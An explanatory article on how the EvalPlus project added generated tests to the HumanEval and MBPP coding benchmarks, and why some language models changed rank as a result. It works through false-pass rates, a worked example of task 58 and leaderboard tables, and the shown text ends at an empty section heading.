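# How model rankings changed when HumanEval and MBPP were given more tests

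## The two benchmarks, the added tests, and what makes two models change places

HumanEval and MBPP are two collections of short Python exercises that researchers use to measure how well language models write code. For each exercise, a model writes a function from a description, and the function passes if it gives the right output on a handful of test inputs. In 2023 the EvalPlus project, run by a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Nanjing University, wrote software that generates many more tests for such exercises, and scored the models again. Nearly every score fell, but not all by the same proportion, so some models changed places.

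### The exercises and the scores

Researchers at OpenAI built HumanEval to test Codex, the model family behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the benchmark's 164 tasks. All were written by hand because the models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises are public. Each task consists of a function's name and inputs and a docstring, which is a programmer's short explanation of what the function does, often with an example or two.

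Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per HumanEval task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) count 9.6 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, the paper that introduced EvalPlus. Four tasks, such as adding two numbers, raise their average considerably because each compares the program with a reference solution on about a hundred random inputs. Without those random checks, the average is 7.3. The median is 7, and at least one task has a single test.

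MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came from Google in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 tasks, each with a solution and three tests. The prompt includes all three tests that the model's program must pass. Some tasks were ambiguous (one asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle"), so Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of them by hand. EvalPlus takes its MBPP tasks from these 426.

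The usual score on both benchmarks is pass@1, the chance that one generated program per task is accepted, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues defined it as a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which for k = 1 is simply c/n.

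The two common ways to produce the programs are greedy decoding and sampled decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most likely token, which gives one program per task. Under sampled decoding it picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures for most models and reported the best result. EvalPlus's public leaderboard ranks models by greedy decoding. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so solving one more or one fewer changes a greedy score by 0.6 percentage points.

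The models fall into several classes. Proprietary models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT run only on their owners' servers, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Among the open models, a base model such as StarCoder or Code Llama has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model such as WizardCoder-CodeLlama is a base model trained further on instructions and answers. A distilled model, usually a small one, has learned largely from text or code that a stronger model generated. Microsoft's phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, roughly fits this description. The classes overlap because many open instruction-tuned models learned from answers that ChatGPT or GPT-4 generated.

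### How EvalPlus adds tests

The weakness of the original tests was already known in 2023. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which presents DeepMind's system for programming contests, estimates how often wrong programs pass the tests of several benchmarks and reports many such cases for HumanEval. The AlphaCode team made extra tests for its own dataset by altering existing inputs, and it also removed poorly tested problems. Together, these changes cut the estimated share of wrong programs accepted from 62% to 4%. Liu and colleagues applied a related idea to HumanEval, then compared the models' scores with the original tests and with the added ones.

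EvalPlus generates test inputs and runs a reference solution to get the correct output for each one. The reference solutions therefore have to be correct, but Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's, affecting 11% of the tasks. In the task that checks whether a date is valid, for example, a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject 31 December 1999, and no original test exposed the error. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before going further.

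The first new inputs come from ChatGPT, which is given each task's reference solution, a few of the existing test inputs, and an instruction to produce new inputs in the same format. Three versions of this prompt yield about 30 inputs per task, which serve as seeds. This stage uses a language model because some functions accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would almost never produce. ChatGPT can read the solution and write valid inputs, but it is too slow and expensive to write thousands of them.

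Most of the volume comes from what Liu and colleagues call type-aware mutation. The program picks an input from the pool at random and makes a small change that suits its data type:

- a number goes up or down by one, and a true/false value becomes a random true/false value;
- a string loses a piece, repeats a piece, or has a piece altered;
- a list loses or repeats an item, or receives an altered copy of one, and that alteration follows the rule for the item's own type.

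For instance, one step could turn the list [5, 3, 2, 8] into [5, 2, 8], [5, 3, 3, 2, 8] or [5, 3, 2, 9]. A valid result goes back into the pool, where later steps can change it again. The target is 1,000 new inputs per task, with a limit of one hour to generate them.

Small random changes easily produce inputs outside the task's intended scope, such as a negative length. Comparing outputs on these inputs would be unfair because the task description does not specify what the function should do with them. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is one or more lines of code that check a condition on the input, such as "n is greater than 0". They discarded any input that violated its task's contract.

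The remaining step is differential testing, which runs the model's program and the reference solution on the same input. The model's program fails if its output differs from the reference output, except that decimal numbers may differ within a tolerance, which is one millionth unless the task specifies another.

A program can also fail by being slow. The original HumanEval allowed three seconds for all of a task's tests together, which makes little sense when there are hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues instead limited each test to four times the reference solution's run time, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. EvalPlus later raised the default minimum to one second. The limit matters for a few tasks on Fibonacci-like sequences, where, as Liu and colleagues note in the slides for their conference talk, models tend to write a recursive function that recomputes the same values over and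 over. Such a function is correct in principle, and the original tests for one of these tasks, fibfib, go no higher than the 14th element, where even the slow version finishes at once. Failing a slow function seems fair enough for fibfib, whose description calls for an efficient one, but is more debatable for the ordinary Fibonacci task, whose description does not.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many as HumanEval, with a minimum of 12 and a maximum of 1,100. The later MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests as MBPP, or roughly a hundred per task. Most of the HumanEval+ tests are redundant, but generating many tests is a way to find the few that catch nearly all the wrong programs. Liu and colleagues picked out a small subset that still reaches the same branches of the reference code, detects the same artificial bugs, and fails the same wrong programs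 from other models. This subset averages 16.1 tests per task, and GPT-4 scores 78.0 on it, compared with 76.2 on the full HumanEval+.

### Task 58

HumanEval's task 58 shows how a wrong program can pass. The function takes two lists and should "return sorted unique common elements". ChatGPT's program finds the common elements and sorts them correctly, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, presumably to remove duplicates, though none are left at that point. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so this conversion can undo the sorting.

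The copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists four tests for this task, two of which also appear as examples in the description. The program passes all four because of how Python stores small sets. As josh.r (2019), a contributor to Python's issue tracker, explained, the standard version of Python stores a small set as a table with eight slots and puts each small positive whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. Python reads the set out by going through the slots in order, so the numbers 0 to 7 happen to come out sorted.

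| Common elements | Slots | Program returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | [] | right |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | [2, 3] | right |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | [2, 3, 4] | right |
| 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, then a later free slot | [1, 5, 653] | right |
| 1, 6, 8 (added by EvalPlus) | 1, 6, 0 | [8, 1, 6] | wrong |

The first four rows are the original tests. In the fourth, 653 leaves a remainder of 5, but slot 5 is occupied, so the number goes in a later slot, which again happens to be the sorted position. The last row comes from an input that EvalPlus added, the list [6, 8, 1] given twice. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0, so it goes to the front.

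The original tests came close to catching this. Three of the four have an 8 in the first list but not in the second, so 8 is never a common element. If the test with [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] had an 8 in the second list too, the program would have returned [8, 2, 3] and failed.

ChatGPT's program for task 58 is a false pass, meaning that it passes the original tests but fails at least one added test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call such programs "false positives" in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They assume that a program is correct if it passes the full set of tests, and point out that if some of these programs are wrong, the original tests accept even more wrong programs than the false positives counted.

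### When two models change places

Call a model's score on the original tests its original score, b, and its score when the added tests count as well its augmented score. The false-pass rate, f, is the number of the model's false passes divided by all its passes on the original tests. A model that passes 80 tasks out of 100, with 8 false passes among them, has b = 80% and f = 10%, and 72 passes remain. In general

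$$\text{augmented score} = b\,(1 - f)$$

The formula also holds for sampled decoding if the model writes the same number of programs for every task and both scores use the same programs. The augmented score cannot be higher than b because a program must still pass the old tests.

Now take two models, with A ahead of B on the original tests. They swap if B is strictly ahead once the added tests count:

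$$b_A(1 - f_A) < b_B(1 - f_B)$$

Dividing both sides by $b_B(1 - f_A)$ gives the condition

$$\frac{b_A}{b_B} < \frac{1 - f_B}{1 - f_A}$$

The left side is A's relative lead, which is greater than 1 because A started ahead. For the models to change places, the right side must also be greater than 1, which happens only if A has the higher false-pass rate. If the two rates are equal, the order cannot change, however weak the old tests were. A benchmark could overstate every model's score by a third and still rank the models correctly. So the average drop in scores, the figure people tend to quote about EvalPlus, is a poor guide to how much the ranking changed.

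Two models change places only if their original scores are close or their false-pass rates are very different. With false-pass rates of 10% for A and 5% for B, the right side is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If B's original score is 60%, A falls behind only if it started below 63.3%. If A's false-pass rate is 15% instead, that threshold rises to about 67%.

Swaps may be uncommon between models far apart in ability. Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ with models of varying strength, and found that weaker models produce false passes at a higher rate. (They were studying what happens when a model keeps trying until the original tests accept a program, so their measure is not quite f as defined here.) They correctly conclude that the original benchmarks can give misleading comparisons, but the trend they found doesn't change the order of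 the models. If the model that is ahead also has the lower false-pass rate, the added tests widen its relative lead. A swap requires the leader to be an exception to the trend, with a higher false-pass rate than a model ranked below it.

GPT-4 was such an exception. In early leaderboard data from EvalPlus, the May 2023 version of GPT-4 falls from 88.4 on HumanEval to 79.3 on HumanEval+, while GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released that November, falls from 85.4 to 81.7. (GPT-4's augmented score here is higher than the 76.2 in the original paper; EvalPlus had in the meantime loosened the time limits and corrected some tests.) Converted into tasks out of 164, the scores look like this:

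| | Passes, original tests | False passes | False-pass rate | Passes, with added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (May 2023) | 145 | 15 | 10.3% | 130 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Nov 2023) | 140 | 6 | 4.3% | 134 |

GPT-4's relative lead was 145/140, or 1.036, which is smaller than the ratio on the right side of the condition, 0.957/0.897, or 1.068, so the two models swap. In task counts, GPT-4 started five ahead but had nine more false passes, so it ended four behind.

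The same difference of nine false passes doesn't change the order when GPT-4 is compared with a lower-scoring model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops from 73.8% to 70.1% in the same data, or from 121 tasks to 115. It too has only six false passes, a rate of 5.0%, which is less than half of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 started 24 tasks ahead of it and was still 15 ahead with the added tests.

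## The first experiment: 26 models scored on both test suites

The paper that introduced EvalPlus covers only HumanEval, because MBPP+ came later. Liu and colleagues scored programs written by 26 models on both the original and the expanded HumanEval tests. All the models except ChatGPT and GPT-4 are open. Eighteen specialise in code, and the other eight are general-purpose language models. The weakest, StableLM, has 7 billion parameters (7B for short) and solves four tasks.

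### The set-up

Most of the models have both a greedy and a sampled score. Sampling used temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and pass@1 was highest at 0.2 for nearly every model and at 0.4 for two. The added tests did not change any model's best temperature for pass@1, so each model's original and augmented sampled scores describe the same programs.

Three models were exceptions. To save time and money, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with greedy decoding and sampled from ChatGPT only at temperature 0.8. CodeGen2-16B, which its developers had released unfinished, also has only a greedy score.

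Liu and colleagues varied the prompt by model, generally following the examples that each model's makers had published. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and WizardCoder-CodeLlama received a short instruction wrapped around the function's name and docstring, whereas a base model continues the code. The output limit was 512 tokens, but the researchers doubled it for ChatGPT on tasks with very long descriptions, because ChatGPT tends to repeat the task and explain its answer at length and would otherwise have run out of space on about 11% of the tasks.

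### Scores on both suites

The table gives the greedy scores of 16 of the 26 models, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Original score | Augmented score | False passes | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 (145) | 76.2 (125) | 20 | 13.8% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 (120) | 64.6 (106) | 14 | 11.7% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 (120) | 63.4 (104) | 16 | 13.3% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 (117) | 67.1 (110) | 7 | 6.0% |
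| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 (85) | 42.7 (70) | 15 | 17.6% |
| Code Llama 13B | 42.7 (70) | 36.6 (60) | 10 | 14.3% |
| Code Llama 7B | 37.8 (62) | 34.1 (56) | 6 | 9.7% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 (56) | 29.3 (48) | 8 | 14.3% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9 (54) | 26.8 (44) | 10 | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7 (47) | 23.8 (39) | 8 | 17.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.5 (27) | 15.2 (25) | 2 | 7.4% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9 (26) | 12.2 (20) | 6 | 23.1% |
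| SantaCoder 1.1B | 14.6 (24) | 12.8 (21) | 3 | 12.5% |
| InCoder 1.3B | 12.2 (20) | 10.4 (17) | 3 | 15.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2 (20) | 10.4 (17) | 3 | 15.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6 (19) | 11.0 (18) | 1 | 5.3% |

The rates here are calculated from the task counts. The paper's text gives drops of 13.1% for GPT-4 and 12.6% for ChatGPT, slightly smaller than the drops calculated from its own scores.

Every model except StableLM loses at least one task. For 20 of the 26 models, the false-pass rate is between 10% and 20%. By the condition for a swap, rates that similar can only reorder models that started close together, and few models did, since the original scores range from 2.4 to 88.4. GPT-4 has the most false passes, at 20, but it started 25 tasks ahead of its nearest rivals and still finishes 15 ahead of the next model.

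The three Code Llama models, which Meta trained to continue code, go against the tendency for weaker models to have higher false-pass rates. Their rate rises with size, from 9.7% to 17.6%, and the sampled programs follow the same pattern. The three models still rank in the same order. The 34B model passed 23 more tasks than the 7B model on the original tests, and the added tests reduce that lead by nine.

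Five of the 325 pairs among the 26 models change order on the greedy scores when the tests are added. Phind-CodeLlama overtakes ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, Vicuna 7B overtakes InCoder 1.3B and GPT-J, and SantaCoder overtakes InCoder 6.7B. Most of the ranking stays the same, but second, third and fourth place change.

### The four published reversals

Liu and colleagues name four pairs of models whose relative ranking changes on HumanEval+. In three pairs the models swap places, and in the fourth the added tests break a tie. In the table, the model that moves ahead comes first in each pair.

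| Pair | Tasks passed, original tests | False passes | Tasks passed, with added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT | 120 and 120 | 14 and 16 | 106 and 104 |
| Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT | 117 and 120 | 7 and 16 | 110 and 104 |
| SantaCoder and InCoder 6.7B | 24 and 26 | 3 and 6 | 21 and 20 |
| Vicuna 7B and InCoder 1.3B | 19 and 20 | 1 and 3 | 18 and 17 |

The first two pairs drew attention because an open model beats a proprietary one. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tie at 73.2 on HumanEval, but on HumanEval+ WizardCoder-CodeLlama scores 64.6 and ChatGPT 63.4. In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe having ChatGPT rewrite about 20,000 programming exercises into harder ones and answer them, then training a 34B version of Code Llama on the roughly 78,000 resulting examples. Their abstract presents the model as comparable to ChatGPT on HumanEval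 and better on HumanEval+. The greedy scores support both claims, but the lead on HumanEval+ is two tasks out of 164, and EvalPlus later published a HumanEval+ score for ChatGPT high enough to erase it.

Phind-CodeLlama has a stronger claim to outperform ChatGPT. Its makers also started from Code Llama and trained it further on programming problems with solutions. It solves three fewer tasks than ChatGPT on the original tests, but it has nine fewer false passes, so it solves six more on HumanEval+ (67.1% to 63.4%). In the slides for Liu and colleagues' talk, ChatGPT, WizardCoder and Phind are second, third and fourth on the original tests, with ChatGPT and WizardCoder tied. On HumanEval+, Phind is second, WizardCoder third and ChatGPT fourth. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models like Phind-CodeLlama write more robust code.

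In the remaining two pairs, the models solve about one task in eight, and the new leader is ahead by a single task. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, overtakes an InCoder model six times its size. Vicuna 7B, a general chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, overtakes the smaller InCoder.

The Vicuna result depends on the version of the paper. In an earlier version, which covered 19 models and used slightly more tests per task, Vicuna 7B passed 17 HumanEval+ tasks instead of 18. That tied it with InCoder 1.3B and GPT-J, so neither of its two rank swaps appears in that version. The changes near the top of the table are also absent, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama were among the seven models added later.

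### The same pairs under sampled decoding

A model's greedy score gives no credit for a task if the model's most likely program is wrong, even if most of the other programs it would write are right. None of the four reversals appears in the sampled scores, which are a natural check because they don't depend on a single program for each task.

| Pair | Sampled pass@1, original tests | Sampled pass@1, with added tests |
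|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT | 61.6 and 69.4 | 54.5 and 62.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT | 71.6 and 69.4 | 67.0 and 62.5 |
| SantaCoder and InCoder 6.7B | 16.6 and 15.6 | 14.2 and 12.4 |
| Vicuna 7B and InCoder 1.3B | 10.9 and 10.0 | 10.3 and 7.9 |

In the last three pairs, the extra tests reverse the models' order under greedy decoding. When the programs are sampled, the model that moves ahead was already leading on the original tests. SantaCoder's greedy score was two points below its sampled score, while InCoder 1.3B's was about two points above.

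The added tests still widen the gap between the models in these pairs. Vicuna 7B's sampled score is 9% higher than InCoder 1.3B's on the original tests and 30% higher on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama's relative lead over ChatGPT grows from about 3% to 7%, and SantaCoder's over InCoder 6.7B from 6% to about 15%. In all three pairs, the model with the lower false-pass rate under greedy decoding also has the lower rate under sampling. This difference in how reliable the accepted programs are seems more meaningful than the change in rank, which depended on a slim lead in the greedy run.

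Under sampling, WizardCoder-CodeLlama trails ChatGPT by about eight points on both suites and has a higher false-pass rate, 11.5% against 9.9%. Taken at face value, this contradicts the greedy result, but the model's sampled score is unusually low. It is 11.6 points below its greedy score, while no other model in the experiment drops more than six points.

Luo and colleagues also sampled 200 programs per task from WizardCoder at temperature 0.2, and reported 71.5 on the original tests, almost ten points above EvalPlus's 61.6. A difference in the prompt or in how the output was handled may explain the gap, though neither paper identifies one. A score of 71.5 would put WizardCoder ahead of ChatGPT's 69.4 on the original tests. If the false-pass rate from EvalPlus's sampled programs also applied here, WizardCoder would score roughly 63.3 on the augmented tests, just above ChatGPT's 62.5. The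 added tests therefore don't reverse the ranking with either starting score, but WizardCoder leads if it is 71.5 and ChatGPT leads if it is 61.6.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 probably put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Low temperatures usually give the best pass@1, and every other sampled model in the experiment did best at 0.2 or 0.4. ChatGPT's greedy score on the original tests is 3.8 points higher than its sampled one.

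This matters most for the comparison with Phind-CodeLlama, whose sampled lead over ChatGPT on the original tests is only 2.2 points. If ChatGPT had scored 72 or 73 at temperature 0.2, it would have been ahead on the original tests and quite possibly behind on HumanEval+, as in the greedy run. The sampled scores therefore can't rule out this reversal. They are stronger evidence against the reversals in the two pairs of small models, which don't involve ChatGPT.

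The experiment includes one comparison at equal temperatures. On pass@10 and pass@100, the chance that at least one of 10 or 100 programs passes, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama did best at 0.8, as ChatGPT did. Phind leads ChatGPT on both suites. On pass@10, for example, it leads by 90.5 to 88.6 on the original tests and by 85.0 to 82.1 with the added ones. WizardCoder trails ChatGPT on both suites at pass@10. At pass@100 it leads by 94.5 to 94.0 on the original tests but trails by 88.9 to 91.1 with the added ones, which is the opposite of the published reversal. These measures reward variety as well as accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about pass@1.

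Phind, the company that made Phind-CodeLlama, gives yet another figure in its model card, 73.8% on the original tests, from one program per task sampled at temperature 0.1. That is 121 tasks, one more than ChatGPT's 120 in the EvalPlus experiment, so this figure doesn't show a reversal either. A single sampled run could easily solve four more or four fewer tasks than a greedy run, so 73.8% is no better an estimate than EvalPlus's 71.3%. Only the order on the original tests is in doubt for this pair, because Phind-CodeLlama is ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+ in every comparison that Liu and colleagues made.

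Sampling produces swaps of its own. Among the 24 models with sampled scores there are four:

- Vicuna 7B overtakes GPT-J.
- Vicuna 13B overtakes InCoder 6.7B.
- CodeGen2-3B also overtakes InCoder 6.7B.
- CodeGen2-7B overtakes CodeGen-2B.

In each case, the model that falls behind had led by half a point or less. The earlier version of the paper used the second of these as an example, and the later version replaced it with the pairs from the greedy run.

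Only Vicuna 7B and GPT-J swap places under both kinds of decoding. In the greedy run, GPT-J leads by 20 tasks to 19 on the original tests and trails by 17 to 18 with the added tests. In the sampled scores, its lead of 11.3 to 10.9 becomes a deficit of 9.5 to 10.3. Liu and colleagues don't mention this pair, perhaps because nobody was choosing between these two models for programming. The margins are all under one percentage point, and it would take a statistical test to tell whether gaps this small could be due to chance.

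### Which added tests make the difference

The reduced suite, with 16.1 tests per task, helps show which of the added tests affect the scores. It has to reach the same branches, detect the same artificial bugs and fail the same wrong programs as the full suite. Liu and colleagues tried these three rules separately and together. The artificial bugs are copies of the reference solution with one small change, such as "<" turned into "≤".

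For the third rule, the researchers picked the tests for scoring each model without using that model's own programs. Otherwise, GPT-4, for example, would be scored on tests picked because its programs fail them, so those programs would be certain to fail.

This comparison covers 19 of the models, whose greedy runs contain 103 false passes in total. Converting the scores into numbers of tasks shows how many of these false passes each selection of tests catches. The test counts include the original tests, which average 9.6 per task.

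| Rule for keeping tests | Tests per task | GPT-4's 20 false passes | ChatGPT's 16 | All 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same branches reached | about 11 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Same artificial bugs detected | about 11 | 9 | 6 | 25 |
| Same wrong programs failed | about 14 | 16 | 13 | 94 |
| All three | about 16 | 17 | 13 | 95 |

About four added tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, find 94 of the 103 false passes. Tests chosen by the two textbook measures of a good test suite find far fewer. Task 58 suggests why. ChatGPT's program for that task can fail when the common elements include an 8, but no branch of a correct solution depends on an 8, so a suite can reach every branch without testing one. Tests based on the reference solution find the mistakes that its structure suggests, but language models often make other mistakes.

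The success of the third rule also means that the models' mistakes overlap a great deal. If each model had failed in its own way, tests that caught the other models' mistakes would have caught few of its own. The mistakes are still spread across nearly all the HumanEval tasks. Liu and colleagues report in their slides that, over all the sampled programs, the added tests lower the pass rate on 156 of the 164 tasks, which means that the original tests for each of those tasks accepted at least one wrong program. Any one model's greedy run contains at most 20 such programs.

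GPT-4 and ChatGPT account for six of the eight false passes that the combined suite misses. This may be because stronger models make rarer mistakes that don't appear in weaker models' programs. If so, any small suite built from older models' errors could overrate the newest ones. The evidence for this is weak, however, because in the earlier version of the paper, a reduced suite of 16.5 tests per task missed only one of GPT-4's false passes and none of ChatGPT's.

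Whether the small models change places also depends on which tests are kept. On the suites that keep only enough tests to cover the same branches or catch the same artificial bugs, SantaCoder and InCoder 6.7B tie at 24 tasks, and Vicuna 7B stays one task behind InCoder 1.3B. Both pairs reverse when the suite includes the tests that had caught other models' wrong solutions, each by one task, as on the full HumanEval+. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama were not among the 19 models, so the comparison doesn't show how few tests would put them ahead of ChatGPT.

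## The public leaderboard: who rose and who fell on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

After its first paper, the EvalPlus project kept scoring new models and published the results on a leaderboard. In early 2024, its data files gave scores with and without the added tests for 68 models on HumanEval and 48 on MBPP. Many of these models came out after the first experiment, including GPT-4-Turbo, Google's Gemini Pro and more than twenty open instruction-tuned models. EvalPlus relies on each model's developers to keep the benchmark tasks out of the training data, so contamination could affect either score.

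### The top 20 on HumanEval

The table lists the 20 models with the highest original scores. GPT-3.5 (May 2023) appears as ChatGPT in the first experiment, and WizardCoder-Python-34B appears there as WizardCoder-CodeLlama. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Original score | Augmented score | Original rank | Augmented rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (May 2023) | 88.4 | 79.3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
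| GPT-4-Turbo (Nov 2023) | 85.4 | 81.7 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct | 81.1 | 75.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| WizardCoder-33B-V1.1 | 79.9 | 73.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| speechless-codellama-34B | 77.4 | 71.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Nov 2023) | 76.8 | 70.7 | 6= | 6= | 0 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 76.8 | 70.7 | 6= | 6= | 0 |
| XwinCoder-34B | 75.6 | 67.7 | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-instruct-v1.5 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
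| code-millenials-34B | 74.4 | 70.1 | 10 | 8= | +2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct | 73.8 | 70.1 | 11 | 8= | +3 |
| GPT-3.5 (May 2023) | 73.2 | 66.5 | 12= | 14= | −2 |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 12= | 17= | −5 |
| CodeLlama-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 65.2 | 14= | 16 | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 72.0 | 67.1 | 14= | 12= | +2 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-33B | 72.0 | 62.5 | 14= | 19 | −5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 17= | 12= | +5 |
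| speechless-coder-ds-6.7B | 71.3 | 64.6 | 17= | 17= | 0 |
| Magicoder-S-CL-7B | 70.7 | 66.5 | 19 | 14= | +5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct | 65.2 | 59.8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 20 models change rank, but none moves more than five places. Of the 190 possible pairs, 18 swap. (WhiteRabbitNeo's 62.5 must be a slip, because no whole number of tasks out of 164 gives that percentage. The nearest possible scores are 62.2 and 62.8, and either would leave it 19th.)

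The models in the middle of the table are very close together, so a fall of five places is less dramatic than it looks. The eight models from 12th to 19th place all pass between 116 and 120 tasks on the original tests, and twelve of the 18 swaps happen among them. Another five happen among the four models from 8th to 11th place, which pass between 121 and 124 tasks. The remaining swap is between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo.

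Within the crowded group, modest differences in false passes are enough to change the rankings. Phind-CodeLlama and Magicoder-S-CL-7B have seven each, WizardCoder-Python-34B has 14, and WhiteRabbitNeo, a model for cybersecurity work, has 15 or 16. WhiteRabbitNeo is one task ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests but seven or eight behind with the added tests, the widest final gap in any of the 18 swaps.

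The five models from 3rd to 7th place all lose about six percentage points and keep their ranks. WizardCoder-33B has 11 false passes and the other four have 10 each. GPT-3.5-Turbo remains tied with the much smaller Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B.

The leaderboard also changes the first experiment's best-known comparison. In the paper, WizardCoder-Python-34B led ChatGPT by two tasks with the added tests, and Phind-CodeLlama led it by six. On the leaderboard, WizardCoder-Python-34B trails ChatGPT by three tasks, and Phind-CodeLlama leads it by one. Of the three models' scores, the only one that differs from the paper's is ChatGPT's score with the added tests, which rose after EvalPlus revised its tests.

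Magicoder-S-CL-7B solves four fewer tasks than ChatGPT on the original tests, but the same number once the extra tests are added. It comes from the University of Illinois group that also runs EvalPlus, so its developers knew the added tests well, though by then anyone could download them.

Across all 68 models on the list, 38 of the 2,278 pairs (1.7%) swap places. The share is 9.5% among the top 20, where the models are closer together. One of the clearest reversals further down involves three models that continued the code without a chat-style prompt. On the original tests, CodeLlama-34B passes 85 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-base 84 and phi-2 80. With the added tests, they pass 72, 73 and 74 respectively, which reverses their order and puts phi-2 ahead of two models more than ten times its size.

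### The top 15 on MBPP

EvalPlus used the 399 hand-checked MBPP tasks that it judged well-formed, so each task accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point of a model's score. GPT-4 (May 2023) and Phind-CodeLlama have no MBPP scores in the files.

| Model | Original score | Augmented score | Original rank | Augmented rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (Nov 2023) | 83.5 | 70.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
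| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Nov 2023) | 82.5 | 69.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WizardCoder-33B-V1.1 | 78.9 | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct | 78.7 | 66.7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-33B | 76.9 | 62.7 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| XwinCoder-34B | 76.2 | 62.4 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| speechless-coder-ds-6.7B | 75.9 | 64.4 | 7 | 5= | +2 |
| CodeLlama-70B-Instruct | 75.4 | 61.7 | 8= | 11= | −3 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 75.4 | 64.4 | 8= | 5= | +3 |
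| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-instruct-v1.5 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| code-millenials-34B | 74.2 | 61.7 | 11 | 11= | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct | 73.2 | 63.4 | 12= | 7 | +5 |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 73.2 | 59.9 | 12= | 13 | −1 |
| Gemini Pro | 72.9 | 57.9 | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| speechless-codellama-34B | 72.4 | 59.1 | 15 | 14 | +1 |

Among these 15 models, 11 of the 105 pairs (10.5%) swap order on MBPP+, close to the rate for the top 20 on HumanEval. The models lose between 13% and 21% of the problems they originally passed, compared with 4% to 13% for the top 20 on HumanEval. This larger drop causes hardly any extra reordering because most of it is common to all the models.

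Among the top four models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo have 51 false passes each, and WizardCoder-33B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct have 48 each. The last two are only one task apart on the original tests, and because they have the same number of false passes, the added tests don't change their order or the gap between them.

Ten of the 11 swaps are among the models between 5th and 12th place. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct gains five places. It is 15 tasks behind WhiteRabbitNeo on the original tests but three ahead on the expanded ones, because it has 39 false passes and WhiteRabbitNeo has 57. The two other models that gain more than one place, Magicoder-S-DS and speechless-coder-ds, are also instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In nine of the 11 swaps, one of these three models moves ahead.

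DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-base has a false-pass rate of 19% on MBPP, higher than all but one of the top 15. Its three descendants are more reliable, and the improvement seems to come from their later training.

Across all 48 models, 28 of 1,128 pairs swap, or 2.5%.

### Moves that recur on both benchmarks

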